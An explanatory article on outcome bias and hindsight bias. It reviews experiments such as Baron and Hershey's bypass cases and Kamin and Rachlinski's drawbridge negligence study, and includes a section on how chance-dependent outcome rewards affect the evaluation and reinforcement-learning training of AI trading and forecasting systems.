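# Outcome bias: judging decisions separately from their outcomes

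## What separates a good decision from a good outcome

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, when the result adds no relevant information about the choice. A driver who gets home safely after six drinks made a bad decision, while a patient who dies in an operation that offered his best chance of a long life may have made a good one. Few people would dispute either judgment in the abstract, but juries, employers and voters usually have to judge a particular choice after they know the result, and they tend to rate it higher if it turned out well.

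*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), whose surgery ratings became the standard demonstration of the bias, opens with a passage from the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who observed that people want to be fortunate as much as wise but fail to distinguish the two. Decision analysis, which treats this distinction as elementary, dates from the 1960s. According to OR/MS Today's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, coined the term after someone at a General Electric seminar asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard held that a probability describes a person's state of knowledge rather than a frequency in the world. On that view, two people with different information can face different odds on the same event, so a decision has to be judged by what the person making it knew.

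A decision is a choice among options, and its outcome is what happens afterwards, including any effects of chance. Judging a decision ex ante means judging it from the position before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post means from the position after. Decision quality is how good the choice was given the person's options, information and aims at the time.

### A bet with known odds

A bag holds seven red balls and three blue ones. A player who knows this and wants only to make money names a colour, then draws a ball without looking. The player wins $10 if the colour matches and loses $10 if it does not. Betting on red is a good decision and betting on blue is a bad one, though either bet can win.

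| | Player wins $10 | Player loses $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on red (good decision) | Red ball comes out: 70% | Blue ball comes out: 30% |
| Bets on blue (bad decision) | Blue ball comes out: 30% | Red ball comes out: 70% |

Someone who looked only at the money would wrongly congratulate the blue player who won and advise the red player who lost to switch colours next time. *Decision Chain*, a teaching page from the Decision Education Foundation, a charity that Howard helped to found, gives an everyday example of each mismatch. One person applies for a job she really wants and does not get it, but she was still right to apply. Another goes a year without car insurance and is lucky to have no accident and get no ticket.

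Whether a bet is good depends on its expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For red it is 0.7 × $10 + 0.3 × (−$10) = $4, and for blue it is −$4. Variance measures how widely the outcomes scatter around the expected value. It is the average of their squared distances from that value, weighted by the same probabilities. A win on red lies $6 above the expected value and a loss lies $14 below it, so the variance is 0.7 × 36 + 0.3 × 196 = 84. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, expresses the scatter in dollars and is about $9.17. Blue has the same variance. The scatter of one draw is more than twice the $4 that the better decision is worth on average, so one result is a poor guide to which colour was the wiser choice.

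Luck matters less when the bet is repeated. If the player bets on red ten times, returning the ball to the bag after each draw, the expected winnings grow tenfold, to $40, while the standard deviation grows only by a factor of the square root of ten, to about $29. A player who bets on red is behind 30% of the time after one draw, about 5% of the time after ten, and almost never after a hundred. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) notes that poker players rely on this reasoning and use "resulting" as a disparaging word for calling a play bad because it lost one hand.

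That guide describes the correct play as the one most likely to win, even if the probability is only 51%. This works for the bag, where wins and losses are the same size, but not for every bet. A bet with a 51% chance of winning $10 and a 49% chance of losing $20 has an expected value of −$4.70. The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, gave a more exact rule: a decision is a bet, and its evaluation must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

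Expected value does not settle every case either. One case in Baron and Hershey offers a choice between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. The gamble has the higher expected value, $240, but a standard deviation of $120. A person with a $200 bill due tomorrow has good reason to take the certain $200. The better decision depends on the chooser's aims, so a judge who knows the odds but not those aims cannot grade the choice.

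### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

People often confuse outcome bias with hindsight bias, the belief, once an outcome is known, that it was more foreseeable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the 1975 paper that started research on hindsight bias, Fischhoff (2003) observes that hindsight and foresight differ formally only in the information available to the observer. He called the tendency to see a reported outcome as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism". Later researchers measure parts of the effect separately. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* distinguishes how foreseeable an event seems, how inevitable it seems, and what people remember having expected.

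An example shows how the two biases differ. A couple is planning an outdoor wedding, and the forecast gives a 10% chance of rain. A tent costs $1,000. Rain without a tent would do $5,000 of damage, so the expected loss from going without one is $500. The couple reasonably decides to skip the tent, and it rains.

The bride's uncle says anyone could have seen the rain coming and puts the chance of it, as of before the wedding, at 40%. At that probability, the expected loss without a tent was $2,000, twice the tent's price, which would make skipping it foolish. His reasoning from the probability is sound, but knowing that it rained has inflated his estimate, which is hindsight bias. The bride's aunt shows outcome bias, because she accepts that the chance was 10% and that nobody could have known more, but still calls it a poor decision because the guests got wet.

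Baron and Hershey describe the same difference as two ways an outcome can affect how someone rates a decision. In the first, the outcome changes the judge's estimate of the probability the decision-maker faced, which then changes the rating. In the second, the outcome changes the rating directly, even if that estimate stays the same. Seeing a saved copy of the forecast should therefore correct the uncle, but it won't help the aunt, because she never doubted the forecast.

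Both paths can operate in one person, and Baron and Hershey expect the combination to distort ratings more than either bias would alone. The indirect path also appears in the philosophy of moral luck, which asks why people blame an agent more for bad consequences that were partly outside the agent's control. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* considers it as a rival to its own explanation. Suppose a negligent driver hits a child. If knowing about the crash makes it seem to have been likely all along, the driver seems less unlucky and therefore more blameworthy.

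Some writers instead distinguish the biases by whether judges recognize the outcome's influence on them. *Investigators are human too*, on inquiries into patient safety incidents, describes hindsight bias as involving a denial that the outcome has influenced the judgment. The uncle would certainly deny it, but the aunt might too if asked, so denial is a less dependable marker than whether the judge has revised their estimate of the probability.

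### What the actor knew and what the judge knows

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, describe an unbiased judge as one who uses only the information available to the decision-maker at the time. Applying that standard requires some bookkeeping about who knew what, and Baron and Hershey supply it by sorting the information about possible outcomes and their probabilities into three classes:

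- **Actor Information**: what only the decision-maker knew at the time of the decision.
- **Judge Information**: what only the judge knows at the time of the evaluation.
- **Joint Information**: what the decision-maker knew then and the judge knows now.

In the bet above, the contents of the bag are Joint Information and the colour of the ball drawn is Judge Information. If the player had noticed by touch that the blue balls were slightly larger and kept quiet about it, that knowledge would be Actor Information, and a bet on blue might have been excellent. The actor and judge can also be the same person at different times, as when an investor reviews her own purchases.

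Whether a judge should consider the outcome depends mostly on how much Actor Information is missing. Suppose half of the players at a table bet on red, which wins 70% of the time, and half bet on blue, which wins 30% of the time. The judge sees whether each player won but not which colour they chose. Because 70% of the winners will have bet on red, compared with 30% of the losers, a win raises the chance that the player decided well from 50% to 70%, and the judge is right to take it into account. Once the judge sees the betting slip, the win adds no information about the decision, and rating the player higher because of it is outcome bias.

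Baron and Hershey accept that when only the outcome is known, it is reasonable to start from the hypothesis that a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident came from bad decisions. Outcomes are especially useful evidence when decision-makers have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. Judging by results is therefore a useful habit, and people may carry it over into cases where they already have all the relevant facts. To demonstrate the bias, a study needs a case with no Actor Information, where the judge has been told the odds exactly as the decision-maker knew them.

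People can also legitimately use outcomes to learn about the odds for next time. A player who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the proportion of red cards, but one who draws from an ordinary deck, returning the card each time, learns nothing because the proportion is already known. Fischhoff makes a similar allowance for history. A judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the weaker side, may properly raise his estimate of 50% on hearing of another such victory. Simple counting would put the new estimate at three in five. That estimate is relevant to the next decision but not to the judgment of the earlier one, since nobody had it when making that decision.

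Punishment is a separate matter, because a legal system may have good reason to punish more severely when the harm is greater. Courts rarely know exactly what a person knew, so the severity of the harm can be a clue to how negligent the person was, and a consistent rule sets a clearer precedent for others. Baron and Hershey grant both points, so they ask about the quality of the thinking behind a decision rather than about responsibility or blame.

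### Scores and rewards for AI systems

The same problem arises in AI because developers and users often judge systems that trade, forecast, plan or play games by outcomes that depend a good deal on chance. Language models already trade real money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 user-funded accounts that language-model agents ran for 21 days in cryptocurrency markets. Benchmarks rank trading models by their returns, yet *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports that two runs of the same model, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models. Forecasting systems face events that happen only once, such as an election. In planning, the costs of a choice can come long after it is made. *Reliability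 and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) uses the Beer Game, a simulation in which firms order stock from one another. The score is based on the costs of holding too much or too little stock, and each order has delayed consequences.

Scores matter more when developers also train on them. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and each trial gets a score. The method shares roots with decision analysis, since according to OR/MS Today it builds directly on Howard's early work on finding good long-run policies. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces the procedure for language models to four steps: developers take a batch of prompts, have the model generate a set of responses to each, have people or a checking program label the responses good or bad, and then adjust the model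 on the labelled examples.

The second step yields different responses to the same prompt because a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and picks among them partly at random. The last step changes the model's internal numbers to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) calls a model in this role a "policy", the field's word for the rule by which it chooses its actions. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

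Levy's (2026) Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at it. The method takes an attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 32 times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The successful attempt gets a weight of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so the update pushes the model strongly towards whatever reasoning came before the correct answer, without anyone having to identify which step helped. This works reasonably well for mathematics problems with checkable answers, since bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number.

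A forecast is different, as Levy shows with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The best possible answer is a probability of 1/6. The penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, where a six counts as 1 and anything else as 0. Over many rolls, the forecast of 1/6 has an average penalty of 0.14, against 0.83 for a forecast that a six is certain, so the penalty favours the right answer. But when a six comes up, the correct forecast has a penalty of 0.69 and the reckless forecast of certainty has none, so the training step rewards the reckless one. Extra rollouts on the same question do not fix this, because all 32 forecasts are scored against the same roll. The luck averages out only over many separate questions.

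The die is a case of outcome-based reward, which is computed only from what happened. *AlphaBet* (2026) trains forecasting agents this way, using each event's outcome to supervise decisions made on several earlier dates. Process-based reward instead depends on how the system reached its decision. Clay and colleagues describe one form, the process reward model, which evaluates intermediate reasoning steps and gives partial credit for them. This method requires a grader that can recognise a good step without waiting for the result, and good steps are much harder to recognise in a forecast or a trade than in algebra.

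## The bypass operation experiments: one decision rated by two outcomes

Baron and Hershey wrote short medical cases that state the odds, so that the judge has no missing facts. In the best known, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. Chest pain has forced him to give up work he enjoyed and interferes with travel and recreation. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other it fails and the man dies.

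Twenty undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated the decision on a scale from 3 to −3. A 3 meant the decision was clearly correct and the opposite choice inexcusable, a 2 meant it was correct all things considered, and a 1 meant it was correct but the opposite would be reasonable too. A 0 meant the two choices were equally good. The negative ratings mirrored the positive ones, with −3 for an inexcusable mistake. The instructions reminded the students to rate the thinking behind the decision. Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

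Each student rated 15 cases, with matching versions as far apart in the sequence as possible. Seven pairs differed only in the outcome:

| Decision | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart operation, doctor decides | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Heart operation, patient decides | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Liver operation, doctor decides | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
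| Liver operation, patient decides | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Worthless test before treating a foot infection | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
| Choice between two tests, result points to disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Choice between two tests, result points to disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The average gap was 0.70. Across the 140 pairs of ratings, students rated the success higher in 44.3%, the failure higher in 9.3% and both the same in 46.4%.

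The choice between two tests is useful because its correct rating can be calculated. The two diseases are equally likely, and treatment always cures disease A but cures disease B only a third of the time. The doctor's test is better at detecting A, and the alternative is better at detecting B. About 59% of patients end up cured with either test, so neither test is better overall and the correct rating is 0. The students rated the choice close to 0 after a success and more than a point below 0 after a failure.

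### Whether the operation was a good bet

The bypass case has no such exact answer, but its numbers give a rough one, which depends on whether the life expectancy of 70 already allows for deaths in surgery. If it does, the man can expect 15 more years with the operation, against 10 without. If it applies only to people who survive the operation, he can expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8. The operation therefore gains him 5 or 3.8 years on average, before counting the relief from pain. Even on the less favourable reading, the risk of death would have to exceed one in three before the operation shortened his life expectancy.

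A patient may care about more than the average number of years he would live. A man who badly wants to be alive next spring could reasonably refuse the operation. If death in surgery counts as 0 and a successful operation as 100, he should refuse only if ten more years in pain are worth more than 92 to him. Someone whose pain has made him give up his job and his travels probably wouldn't value those years that highly. A rating of about 1, which means the decision was correct but had a reasonable alternative, looks defensible, and the students' average was close to that when the patient lived. Baron and Hershey had chosen the 8% figure after a pilot study because it made the decision look difficult.

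### Gambles, competence and decks of cards

In a second experiment, 41 people rated similar cases on a wider scale, from 30 to −30, and again rated decisions higher when they turned out well. In one new case, they also misjudged the value of a test. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise her chance of cancer only to about 17%, so the X-ray cannot change the treatment and the doctor should skip it. Participants rated skipping it at −1.0 if she turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They rated ordering it at 16.8 and 11.2 for the same two outcomes. The outcome shifted their ratings by several points, but their misjudgment of the test shifted them further.

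Baron and Hershey then turned to gambles, which have no medical background to wonder about. They told 40 people that a fair roulette wheel determined every chance event and that the person choosing knew no more than the participants did. One set of cases used the choice mentioned earlier, between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The man choosing learned the gamble's result whichever option he picked.

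| What the man chose | How the gamble came out | Mean rating (30 to −30) |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | Wins $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | Wins nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

Across all the gambles, winning raised the rating of a risky choice by 9.9 points. The last two rows are more surprising, because the man goes home with $200 in both. Participants still rated his choice higher when the gamble he had turned down would have lost, by an average of 5.0 points across the four pairs of this kind. They seem to have compared what he got with what he would have got, since the money he made cannot alone explain the difference.

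A rater might also take "bad decision" to mean "decision that ended badly". Baron and Hershey addressed this by asking participants whether outcomes ought to count. Of the last eight students in the first experiment, seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, yet each of those four rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points. In the fourth experiment, with 29 people, Baron and Hershey analyzed only ratings from participants who said the outcome should not affect their judgment. These people still rated decisions 2.9 points higher after good outcomes, a small gap on a scale that spans 60 points. They also predicted that the luckier doctors would be more competent in future, by 3.4 points out of 100, even though the instructions said other hospital staff carried out every procedure.

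The fifth experiment set outcomes against good reasoning. Each of the 111 participants, all students in Baron's course on decision making, saw only one pattern of results. In the scenario, another student draws from two decks of cards, and a red card wins $20 for both the participant and the other student. Half the cards in the ordinary deck are red, while the mix in the mystery deck is unknown. In one condition, the other student draws from the mystery deck, wins, switches to the ordinary deck and wins again. In another, the student makes the same choices and loses both times.

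Switching decks was a mistake for the winner. If every mix of red and black cards was equally likely at the start, drawing one red card from the mystery deck raises the chance that the next card from it will be red to two in three, compared with one in two for the ordinary deck. Drawing one black card lowers that chance to one in three, so the loser was right to switch. But after the wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the other student choose for them and one became less willing. After the losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

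### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of the bias precisely. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people online, after preregistering their hypotheses and methods. Each person read one version and rated one decision (a between-participants design).

When the doctor decided, the average rating was 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. When the patient decided, it was 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size, divides the gap between such averages by the standard deviation of the ratings. It was 1.10 for doctors' decisions and 0.77 for patients' decisions, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in the original study. Because the original figures come from paired ratings by the same people, the raw gaps are safer to compare. They grew from 0.90 to 1.36 points for doctors' decisions and from 0.25 to 0.86 points for patients'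 decisions.

The change of design probably explains some of this growth. Many of the original students said they had remembered their rating of the earlier version and repeated it, which narrows the gap and can't happen when someone reads only one version. But seeing both versions can also widen the gap by suggesting that the outcome is supposed to matter, and Baron and Hershey ran their card experiment between participants partly for that reason. Aiyer and colleagues also made other changes. Just before the rating, their participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which drew attention to the outcome. The new failure version also said only that the operation failed, not that the man died, which should have weakened the effect if it did anything.

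The cases in which the patient decided give a cleaner estimate of outcome bias. Some participants objected on ethical grounds to the doctor making the choice at all, and more did so after a failure (29 people) than after a success (16). Hardly anyone raised ethical objections when the patient decided.

The replication also complicates the idea that people recognise outcome bias as an error. Only 44 participants said that outcomes probably or definitely should not count, and they still showed the bias, with average ratings of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure (d = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the others said that outcomes should count. They answered this question after giving their rating, so some may have been defending it. Even so, unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of them were not breaking a rule they accepted.

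### Doctors judging doctors

Students and online volunteers rarely assess medical decisions, but doctors do so in hospital reviews and malpractice cases. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave four emergency cases to 191 Dutch doctors, most of them emergency physicians. For each case, chance determined whether a doctor read of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The group with no outcome supplies a baseline that both bypass studies lack. In three of the cases, the outcome changed how many doctors called the care adequate:

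| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

The labels in brackets are the quality levels the researchers assigned in advance. Bad outcomes lowered ratings most when care was good, and good outcomes raised them most when care was poor. This is partly because a rating of 8% has little room to fall. In the fourth case, a headache that the doctors had treated excellently, the outcome made no significant difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest this was because everyone recognised how rare the bad outcome was.

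These doctors also showed hindsight bias. They estimated the chance of a bad outcome in the abdominal case at 32% after reading that one had occurred and at 15% after reading no outcome. The fall in their ratings therefore reflects both biases. The bypass case isolates outcome bias better because it gives every reader the same odds. More experienced doctors rated the care no differently from less experienced ones.

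van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested people whose judgments decide whether trainees pass. Sixty-two supervisors of trainee general practitioners in Rotterdam each graded six written cases, three with good outcomes and three with bad ones. In one case, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers in one version, and in the other gets worse because there was a clot.

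The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes and 5.25 after bad ones. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so luck could decide whether a trainee passed. The study doesn't establish which grade the reasoning deserved, but the lower one may have been fairer, because the trainee overlooked the alternative diagnosis in both versions.

Supervisors also made 31% more critical points after bad outcomes. About 97% of all their feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning and hardly any mentioned the result, so a trainee reading it would have had little reason to suspect that the outcome had prompted the extra criticism. The supervisors graded each case again after writing the feedback, and the gap stayed the same, so writing it had not corrected the bias.

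### Could readers be inferring hidden information?

A reader of the bypass case might suspect that the doctor knew something the text leaves out, and even a slight suspicion of this kind can justify a lower rating after a death. Suppose one patient in ten is frail and has a 35% risk of dying in surgery, while the other nine have a 5% risk, so the overall risk is still 8%. The doctor can see who is frail, but the reader cannot. Counting years as before, on the less favourable reading, surgery on a frail patient is a slightly bad bet, with 9.75 expected years against 10. If the patient dies, the chance that he was frail is 44%, compared with 7% if he survives, so a death is evidence that the doctor took a bad bet.

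Baron and Hershey accept that their participants may not have believed what they were told, but argue that their judgments would still be biased unless they had good reason to disbelieve it. This argument is fair for the bypass case, whose text states the risk, but weaker for the Dutch emergency cases, where doctors had to estimate the risk themselves.

Experiments give a better answer when participants have nothing to infer from the outcome. The roulette gambles come close, and Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, went further by using real money and a simulated die. One player, the principal, wins $6 if the die lands on a winning number. The principal starts with one winning number, and another player, the agent, can buy up to four more for the principal at 50 cents each. The principal sees exactly how many the agent bought and can then pay to reduce the agent's earnings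 by up to $4. The principal therefore learns nothing more about the agent's generosity from the roll. Yet principals took away about $1.50 on average after a losing roll and about $0.50 after a winning one. When they had to decide before seeing the roll, their punishments tracked the agent's generosity twice as closely.

Disappointment at losing $6 cannot fully explain the punishment. Outsiders with no stake in the roll also punished unlucky agents, and luck affected their decisions just as strongly.

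### Why outcomes change the ratings

Baron and Hershey propose three explanations. People may apply the rule of judging by results, which is usually sound, to cases where it doesn't fit. The outcome may make some arguments more noticeable, so that a death in surgery draws the reader's attention to the 8% risk. Or people may treat luck as a personal trait, as if some doctors had a gift for choosing operations that go well.

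Baron and Hershey tested the salience explanation directly by asking participants in the second experiment to rate the importance of each argument for and against a decision, such as the chance that the operation might kill the patient. If salience causes the bias, arguments for the decision should seem more important after a success. This happened when a doctor chose the operation, but not when a patient did or in the X-ray cases, although the outcome affected ratings of the decision in all three. The researchers could not explain the difference. In the gambles, the importance ratings shifted with the outcome the man experienced but not reliably with the one he had passed up. Salience therefore explains at most some of the bias.

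Some participants plainly believed that luck is a personal trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". This belief could explain the higher competence predictions for lucky doctors, but so could a simpler process in which people decide that the choice was bad and then conclude that the doctor is less able. Either explanation could also account for the correlation of 0.85 between people's bias in one set of ratings and their bias in the other.

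Brownback and Kuhn came closer by showing outsiders one round and paying them to guess how many numbers the agent bought on average over all 13. The outsiders guessed lower for unlucky agents, by about as much as if the agent had bought a quarter of a standard deviation fewer numbers in that round. This supports the trait explanation, since the die had no bearing on the agent's other rounds. But bad luck affected the outsiders' punishments as much as a drop of 1.4 standard deviations in purchases. If they had punished agents only for seeming stingy in general, luck should have had about the same effect in both tasks. Its effect was several times larger on the punishments, so beliefs about character probably explain only a small part of them.

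The idea that people overapply the rule fits nearly all of these results, including the bias among people who reject the rule when asked about it. But it fits partly because none of these experiments tested it directly. A direct test would first give one group practice in a setting where outcomes indicate how well others chose, and another group practice in a setting where they don't, then check whether the first group showed more bias on the bypass case.

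## The drawbridge and flood experiments: hindsight bias in negligence cases

Readers of the bypass case know the exact risk of the operation, but courts rarely have a figure like that. In a negligence case, a judge or jury must decide whether the defendant took reasonable care given what he knew, or should have known, before the accident. They usually have to estimate the risk themselves, after learning that the accident happened.

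*Hindsight Bias*, a review by Roese and Vohs (2012), gives the example of a patient who sues a doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray with an obvious growth, testifies that the first doctor should have spotted the tumour. The first doctor could not have seen the later X-ray.

### One war with four endings

Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage described the Gurkhas as only some 12,000 strong, but brave and fighting in mountains that suited their raids. The students estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes, totaling 100%. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had happened, with a different outcome for each group,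 so three of these groups received a false report.

The table shows the averages for one set of 100 students, 20 in each group:

| Outcome | Probability with no outcome reported | Probability when told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

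Fischhoff repeated the procedure with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised the average probability students gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with an average of 10.8. The effect is easier to apply to other cases when expressed in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and reporting an outcome roughly doubled its odds.

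The reported outcome also changed which facts students considered relevant. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who had read no outcome.

Nobody had told these students to disregard the outcome, so some of them may have used it as information. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who didn't know. Another 94 students had to guess how students elsewhere, who hadn't been told an outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had read none. This task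 is the closest to a juror's, since a juror has to work out how the risk looked to someone else.

Fischhoff also describes a study that compared people's predictions with their later memories of them. Shortly before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

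### How large the bias is

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. They tested 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main comparisons. Pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of d = 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.37. The other failure, by Pinto (2024), has a similar title and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two failures may come from the same data.

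Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a steadier estimate. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham's *The hindsight bias* (1991) covered 122 studies and found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and giving it a higher probability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004), by Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, covered 95 studies and found an average effect size of d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42.

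These figures are similar, since a correlation of .17 corresponds to a d of about 0.35 when the two groups are of equal size. If estimates follow a bell curve, a d of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it, compared with 50% if there were no bias. A correlation of .17 means that knowing the outcome accounts for only about 3% of the variation in people's estimates, since .17 squared is about 0.03.

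The average may also overstate the bias in court cases. Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham thought the bias might be less worrying than researchers had assumed. They calculated that it would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, and possibly none, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

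Even a modest shift can matter, though, when a decision depends on whether a probability is above or below a fixed threshold, as it can in negligence cases.

### The Duluth drawbridge

In a 1947 case about a barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for reasonable care as a formula. B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause. A defendant who skipped the precaution was negligent if B was less than P × L. The formula assumes that the precaution would have prevented the accident, and P has to be the probability as it appeared beforehand.

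Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment around this test. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched a slide show, with a soundtrack of about half an hour, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The river usually froze in winter and boats stopped using it, so the city had to decide whether to keep a bridge operator on duty. Ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and dam the river, and an operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge.

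The foresight group sat as members of a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others sat as jurors and learned that the city had decided against an operator, that a loose barge and ice had blocked the river in the bridge's first winter, and that the flood had damaged a bakery, whose owner was suing. The same actors played the same six witnesses in both settings and gave almost identical testimony.

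An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring one was worth the cost only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Participants were told this threshold and had to estimate the chance themselves.

The evidence left room for disagreement. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years (8.3%), but never as high as the new bridge. In ten years, one dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter. Another said it had happened four or five times in 40 years, though he couldn't recall the occasions.

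| Group | What they decided | Share in favour of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Planning committee, before any flood | City should hire an operator | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| Jurors, after the flood | City was negligent not to | 15 of 26 (57.7%) |
| Jurors with an instruction about hindsight | City was negligent not to | 14 of 25 (56.0%) |

Three quarters of the committee members made a choice that most of the jurors called negligent. With the two juries combined, the gap is 33 percentage points. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 54 points, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

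In the third group, the judge told jurors at the start to consider how the events leading to the accident could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. These instructions made almost no difference. But a comparison of 26 people with 25 is too small to rule out an improvement of more than 20 points, so the instructions may still have reduced hindsight bias, even though they didn't eliminate it.

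### How a small shift flips the verdict

Suppose a juror would have put the chance of a flood at 6% before the event. The expected loss is 0.06 × $1,000,000 = $60,000 a year, less than the $100,000 cost of an operator, so the city acted reasonably. If learning of the flood doubles the juror's odds, as in Fischhoff's experiments, odds of 6 to 94 become 12 to 94, a probability of about 11%. The expected loss rises to about $113,000, and the juror would find the city negligent. Doubling the odds would change the verdict of anyone whose original estimate was between about 5.3% and 10%.

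The participants' own estimates fit this pattern. Committee members who turned down the operator put the chance of a flood at 7.0% on average, within the range where doubling the estimate would change the verdict. Across all participants, the average estimate was about 9% for the committee, below the threshold, and about 13% for the jurors, above it.

The bias here was larger than usual. If estimates followed a bell curve, an average-sized shift of d = 0.39 would have raised the share above the threshold from 24% to about 38%. The jury results imply a shift of roughly 0.9. Some of the excess may be due to chance, and some may come from the setting, because a trial assigns blame and a planning committee does not. Kamin and Rachlinski also gave no instruction on the burden of proof, which in a real trial falls on the person suing.

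The estimates do not show how the outcome changed the verdicts, either. Among people who favoured the precaution, jurors gave an average probability of 17.8% and committee members 15.9%. Among those who didn't, the figures were 6.5% and 7.0%. Neither difference between jurors and committee members was significant. The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations. Jurors may have raised their estimate of the risk and then found negligence, which is hindsight bias, or they may have decided that the city should pay and then written down a number above 10%, which would be closer to outcome bias.

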